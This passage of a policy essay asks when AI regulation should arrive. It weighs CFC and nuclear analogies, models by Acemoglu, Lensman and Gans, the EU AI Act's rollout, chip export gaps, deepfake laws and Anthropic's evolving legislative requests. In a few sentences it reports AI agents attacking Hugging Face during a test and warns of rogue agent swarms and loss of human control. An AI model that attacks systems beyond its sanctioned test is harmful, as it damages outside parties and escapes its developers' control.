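|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, a handful of companies | Few sellers of closed models; anyone can run open ones |
| Physical bottleneck | Yes, advanced chips and large data centres | Weak for small models, stronger for the largest or for mass use |
| Measurable harm | Some incidents, but the worst harms are predictions | Yes for fraud and break-ins, though AI's part is often hard to prove |
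| Affordable substitutes | Few for the developer | Often, such as a weaker or better-protected model |
| Costly to copy | Chips are; weights and methods are not | Access to a closed model is; downloaded weights are not |

Frontier AI development looks more like making CFCs than like sharing songs, because regulators can find the companies and their data centres. The bottleneck is weaker than it was for CFCs, however, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year.

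Checking compliance would also be harder. Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 emissions from thousands of miles away, but AI training releases no comparable gas, and a busy data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing.

The comparison between CFCs and AI is weakest on substitutes. Du Pont could stop making CFCs and sell something else to the same customers. An AI company that gave up frontier models for good would have no replacement expected to earn as much. It would give up less in a temporary slowdown, since it could keep selling the models it already had.

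A company that sells access to a closed model has to obey the law to stay in business, as a streaming service does. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home is harder to regulate, like a person with a folder of copied songs. Unlike old cars, which eventually leave the road, a downloaded model does not wear out. It can become obsolete, which helps when newer models have better safeguards, but an attacker can keep using the old one for as long as it works.

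Rules can still control how people use a widespread tool, though the results vary. Pixel Envy's *The Best Time to Regulate A.I. Is Today* describes how American telemarketers claimed for years to police themselves before the government created a Do Not Call list in 2003. The list worked well at first. Then calling became very cheap, underfunded regulators fell behind, and fraudsters ignored the list. In 2019 the United States began requiring phone companies to verify where calls came from, with mixed results. That approach regulates the network every caller must use, and some AI rules could similarly work through cloud companies or banks.

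### Technologies that people turned down

Some technologies never spread far even though someone could have gained from them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people gave up something valuable because of harm that would fall on others, or because of ethical concerns. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. The benefits might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented even small outdoor experiments.
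- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries have given up benefits worth tens of billions of dollars a year, as well as thousands of lives that cleaner air would have saved.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical rules discouraged them, and the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

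Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws several lessons from these studies, though he warns that some of what he writes is very speculative. One is that scientists have unusual power while a field is small. Few researchers published on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Another lesson is that regulators tend towards caution, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

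Limits on using a technology can slow its development too. Until about 1970, American and French nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then opposition and regulation reduced construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. Korzekwa is unsure whether the same would happen with AI, because a company may be able to build dangerous systems without selling them widely.

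These cases show that societies can turn down something valuable, sometimes for poor reasons, but not that the restraint was wise. Korzekwa himself thinks public support for today's nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", and a faster vaccine would have saved many lives.

Heninger also examined the common fear that developers might make a sudden leap when an AI pause ended, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime. He looked at several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies and found no good example of such a leap. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and jumped in the 1960s when drivers began using jet engines. One reason, according to AI Impacts, is that temporary bans tend to last or to be followed by stricter rules, as happened with recombinant DNA. This tendency also supports the fear that a pause would never end.

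### Cases that are easy to miss

Maas's project covers a wider range of cases. When he described it in an online comment, he had gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, and he warned that many needed much more study. Some of the delays in *Paths Untaken* came from misunderstanding. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other plans ended because of cost, political infighting or concern about risk. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

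He argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the weapons that countries built, while abandoned plans get little mention or never become public. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

The method is also biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts chose examples that looked promising, and Maas searched for technologies that people had delayed or dropped. Neither started from a list of all tempting technologies and counted how many went ahead, so their cases cannot show how common restraint is. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists CFCs and various weapons as plausible examples, but the group had not investigated them. The rules on ozone and leaded petrol are famous partly because they worked, so they are not a fair sample of late regulation either.

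Another objection is that many of the people who held back had little to gain. Geoengineering would mostly benefit the world at large, not whoever paid for it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* judges that oil companies, an obvious candidate to fund it, would have gained only marginally. A drug company could not have kept most of the value of an earlier covid vaccine. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Some of Maas's examples have a similar problem. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further.

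Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample to this objection, since governments had powerful reasons to want them and most of those that considered building them still stopped. But they often stopped under pressure from a superpower, and no AI company faces that kind of pressure from a rival.

AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier. Maas mentions long projects that earned nothing along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. AI companies earn billions from each step towards more capable systems, and several are building at once. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that politicians will find it harder to say no to AI than to nuclear power, because a reactor takes many years to repay its cost, while a developer can train and sell an AI model within a year.

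In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread, because copying takes fewer skills than inventing and the benefits are already clear. By that reasoning, the history of restraint offers more hope for regulating AI systems that nobody has built than for regulating those that people can already download.

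However, even the control that governments achieved over nuclear technology might not be enough for the most extreme risks. Two badly run power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most of them prevents most of the harm. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a treaty that limited the number of developers to nine, as the world has done with nuclear powers, would still fail.

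## Does it matter when AI rules arrive?

Late rules on lead and CFCs did a lot of good but could not undo decades of earlier harm. Rules that come too early may restrict the wrong thing or block a harmless product. Economists weigh the value of waiting for more information against the risk of irreversible harm.

### A two-year example

Suppose a government can allow a new AI product now or hold it back for a year. The product brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 20% chance that it also does damage worth 40 a year, for a net loss of 30. On average, a year of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so a government that expected to learn nothing more would allow it.

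Now suppose that everyone will know by the end of the first year whether the product is harmful, even if nobody has used it. A government that waits gets nothing in the first year. In the second it allows the product only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A government that allows the product immediately gets 2 in the first year. The second year is again worth 8 if it can withdraw a harmful product, but only 2 if it can't.

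The answer changes if people can discover the harm only by using the product, because a year's delay then teaches them nothing:

| How people discover the harm | Can the government withdraw the product? | Allow it now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| With time | No | 4 | 8 |
| Only through use | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Only through use | No | 4 | 2 |

Waiting is better only when time alone reveals the harm and the government might be unable to withdraw the product. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that withdrawal fails is above one in three. For a model whose weights anyone can download, withdrawal is almost certain to fail.

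### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, it does damage in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

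In the paper's main example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it.

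The best plan is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its capability. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

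This result applies more to the end of the process than to the beginning. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first industries should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower-growing one after about 18. The slow start is partly due to caution, but the old and new technologies are also equally good at first in the example, so nobody initially gains by switching.

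The finding also depends on several conditions. The damage must exceed the benefits and grow in proportion to the technology's capability. If the damage is smaller, faster growth can justify faster adoption, and the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), states that damages must be large. Some of the harm must be irreversible, and people must learn about it at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. The two economists chose their numbers to illustrate the model, so 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI.

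Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A government could correct this by taxing its use, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, the right tax for each industry is highest at the start and falls as years pass without harm. Governments usually do the reverse, leaving a technology alone until it causes harm and then tightening the rules.

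### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover the technology's harms by using it, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Under that assumption, regulators have a reason to allow the technology sooner.

In the two-year example, a government that can withdraw the product should allow it if the chance of harm is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the first year loses money on average, but the loss is worth accepting to find out whether the product is safe. If the government cannot withdraw the product, a partial release is best. Releasing it to two-thirds of users is worth 4.7, compared with 4 for releasing it to everyone and 2 for waiting.

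Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many products, such as drugs. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A chatbot might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or help them over the years by teaching them in new ways. A test before release would probably not show either effect.

Another argument for speed comes from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which describes a growth model in which richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but society reaches safety sooner. For example, a 1% annual risk of catastrophe for 50 years gives a total risk of about 39%, while a 1.5% annual risk for 25 years gives about 31%. The argument fails if society doesn't spend its new wealth on safety, or if haste makes the technology itself much more dangerous.

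Both kinds of learning apply to AI, but to different dangers. Before Anthropic released Mythos generally, it learned that the model could find software flaws, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Regulators can learn about such dangers before millions of customers use a model, which supports early rules on them. The attack also shows that a test can do real harm if the developer does not contain it. AI's effects on schools and jobs appear mostly once people use it, and governments can often adjust those uses later, so the case for waiting is stronger there.

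### Five years from proposal to fine

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators spent much of 2023 arguing about general-purpose models and agreed on a text that December.

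The act came into force in August 2024, but its rules took effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could fine those developers only from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission therefore took 64 months to go from proposing the act to having the power to fine. If open-weight models trail the frontier by three to eight months, that was enough time for a capability to spread to them between eight and 21 times. But the act is less outdated than this comparison suggests, because it also covers models that did not exist when legislators wrote it. The delay matters most for models that developers released in the meantime. Developers with a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

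The draft's plan to regulate AI only by its use became outdated with the arrival of general-purpose models, which have no single use. The final act identifies the riskiest models using a threshold for computing power, which is also becoming outdated as training grows more efficient. This problem is easier to fix because the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

The rules on particular uses have aged better. An employer can discriminate with an old model or a new one, and the law can apply to both. But even these rules have run late, though new models were not the cause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

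### The chips that stayed legal for a year

The United States acted much faster on chips, but it left a gap in its rules. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within the second limit. Its H800 exchanged data at less than half the speed of the H100 but did most AI calculations just as fast.

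In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. That October the US government closed the gap in its export rules by dropping the limit on data exchange and restricting chips by their computing performance. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

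The 2022 rules came soon enough, but their design was flawed, and the delay that mattered was the year the government took to correct it. A quicker correction would have kept many of these chips out of China, but it is hard to say how much it would have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's engineers found ways around the H800's slower connections, and other companies smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

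Announcing a rule in advance can also defeat part of its purpose by giving buyers time to stockpile. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines, and the new licensing rules took effect in September. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the main Dutch manufacturer, rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly delivering older orders, so stockpiling explains at most part of the rise.

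### Fake intimate images

People began sharing AI-made pornographic videos of celebrities on Reddit in late 2017. In 2019 Virginia made it a crime to share such images without consent, but Congress passed no federal ban until the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. By then free websites could "undress" a photograph in seconds. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which people had visited more than 200 million times in six months.

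The federal act made it a crime from May 2025 to publish the images, but gave online platforms another year before they had to remove images within 48 hours of a complaint. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people and posted them on X. Victims could not yet rely on the 48-hour rule, and this is the clearest example here of harm caused by timing. xAI restricted Grok's image feature within weeks, after regulators in several countries opened investigations.

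Regulators could pressure xAI because it controlled the model. An earlier ban on publishing images would not have removed the open image generators that people run at home, but it might have discouraged people from building businesses around them.

It is hard to tell how much the bans have reduced abuse. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for such videos, closed in May 2025, about a week after Congress passed the act. The site blamed the loss of a service provider, and it is unclear whether the law influenced that provider. Most victims also never report the abuse, so a rise in complaints could mean that the law is working.

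### Early evidence from the states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 only in 2026, so it is too early to learn much from either about the effects of such laws.

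The effects in California are easiest to see in company documents. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". Anthropic dropped its old pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law allowed it to do so.

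Most of the largest American developers had published frameworks before California required them, so those frameworks were not a result of the law. But the law may have come in time to stop companies from abandoning or quietly ignoring them. Passing it earlier would probably not have made it much stronger, since the governor had already vetoed a tougher bill in 2024.

### Writing the rule before the danger appears

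A government can also pass a law early but make its main burden depend on later evidence. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that rules made too early could be badly designed, but that a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He suggests that companies publish rough *if-then commitments* early, such as Anthropic's policy of adding safeguards when its models reach set levels of capability, and improve these commitments over time.

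A law could work in the same way. If a model can plan and carry out an attack on a defended network, the law might require its developer to protect the weights to a certain standard before using the model further. If no model ever reached that level, the law would cost little beyond the tests.

Fist and Khan make a similar case for preparing early in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They are uncertain how soon AI will automate its own development, so they want the United States to take steps now that would let the government slow development later if necessary, but would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

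A threshold helps only if crossing it has consequences. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company had already dropped its pledge to pause, so it could decide for itself what to do next, whereas a law could set the response in advance.

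Legislators also have to decide how early the trigger should take effect. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* quotes its definition of catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Cato, a free-market think tank, likes clear thresholds because vague ones let officials punish companies they dislike. But the draft generally let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). By then people might already have copies of the model. A trigger based on capability could take effect months earlier, though it would sometimes block a model that would have done no harm.

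### A waiting period for each new model

A waiting period does not depend on a test that identifies the danger. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the models that follow it. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop the cycle of models helping to build their successors from speeding up out of control. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Constantin reports that Amodei calls it an experiment that may get longer.

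The wait would slow AI development more as development got faster. If each model helped to build the next and training took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Developers now take months to build each major model, so even a 90-day wait would slow them only moderately, but it would keep them from producing a new generation every week if that became possible.

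Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, considers the proposed periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams. He says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Six generations a year would be much faster than today's pace, which supports his claim. A company could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, or label capabilities work as safety research.

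### Leaving it to the courts

Liability avoids some of the timing problem because legislators do not have to predict which harm will occur. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. For example, if carelessness creates a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, the company should be willing to spend up to $100 million to remove that risk.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. He argues that a company should not escape a lawsuit just because it complied with AI safety rules, thezvi reports.

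Liability can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when their suppliers faced a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions might have helped patients. Liability also remains weakest against disasters large enough to bankrupt the company.

### Amodei's changing requests

Anthropic's own requests changed quickly as its models became more capable:

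| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei wanted the law to do |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Make developers publish their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents |
| June 2026 | Require outside tests and strong security, and let the government block or reverse a release |
| November 2026 | Also require risk assessments before training or internal use, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and block training when safety has not kept up with capability |

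In June 2026, Amodei explained the first change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping to use the disclosed information to design better rules. He thought Mythos had since shown that the risks were real.

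He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. A government agency or government-authorised private testers would test models above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He said stricter measures might become necessary soon, but added, "I don’t think we should get ahead of ourselves."

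Five months later he asked for several of those stricter measures. The Hugging Face attack and faster automation of AI research gave him good reasons to change his mind. But he had also written in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act. If so, rules designed only for today's models will be out of date by the time they arrive.

The disclosure stage was still useful. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, says companies' risk reports often reveal embarrassing, alarming or enlightening things. Without them, legislators would know much less about what to regulate. But Anthropic had been using capability triggers in its own policy since 2023, and it could have asked for them at the same time as disclosure.

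Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for its proposals. He says the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was the October draft, which would have overridden some state AI laws. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Bullock says Anthropic now "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". The company may have changed its position in that month, but its support for the draft is better evidence of what it was willing to lobby for than the essay.

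Others think the November proposals are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could give dangerous work official approval. If they are right, the timing of a test matters less than whether anyone can trust the result.

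Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who criticised Amodei's essay, has the opposite worry. He says Amodei spends pages on making AI behave and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. The Cato Institute wants a judge to review any order to shut down a model. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could slow the response to an emergency unless the law let the order take effect before the hearing.

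### The next Congress

Congress did not act before the November 2026 elections. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes senators' talks on a bipartisan safety bill, which sources said were largely a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-September there was almost no chance of passing anything before the vote.

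*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

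Even with these majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass most laws, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. To override a veto by Trump, who remains president until January 2029, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable. National Law Review warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

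Chip controls have better prospects. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says that the outgoing Congress may tighten them before January. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push to do so through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. thezvi says Amodei supports three chip bills that could be added to the defence bill. These chip bills would help keep the American lead over China, but they would not make American developers slow down.

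The new committee leaders can investigate companies without passing a law. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. States may act sooner than Washington, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

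If Congress passed a law in the spring of 2027 and took as long as the EU to phase in its enforcement, regulators could not fine a developer until 2029. In September 2026 Amodei estimated that the danger from a swarm of rogue agents was only six to 12 months away. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime, because "passing laws can take time". Congress could shorten the wait by applying simple duties immediately, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights, while giving regulators longer to write the tests.
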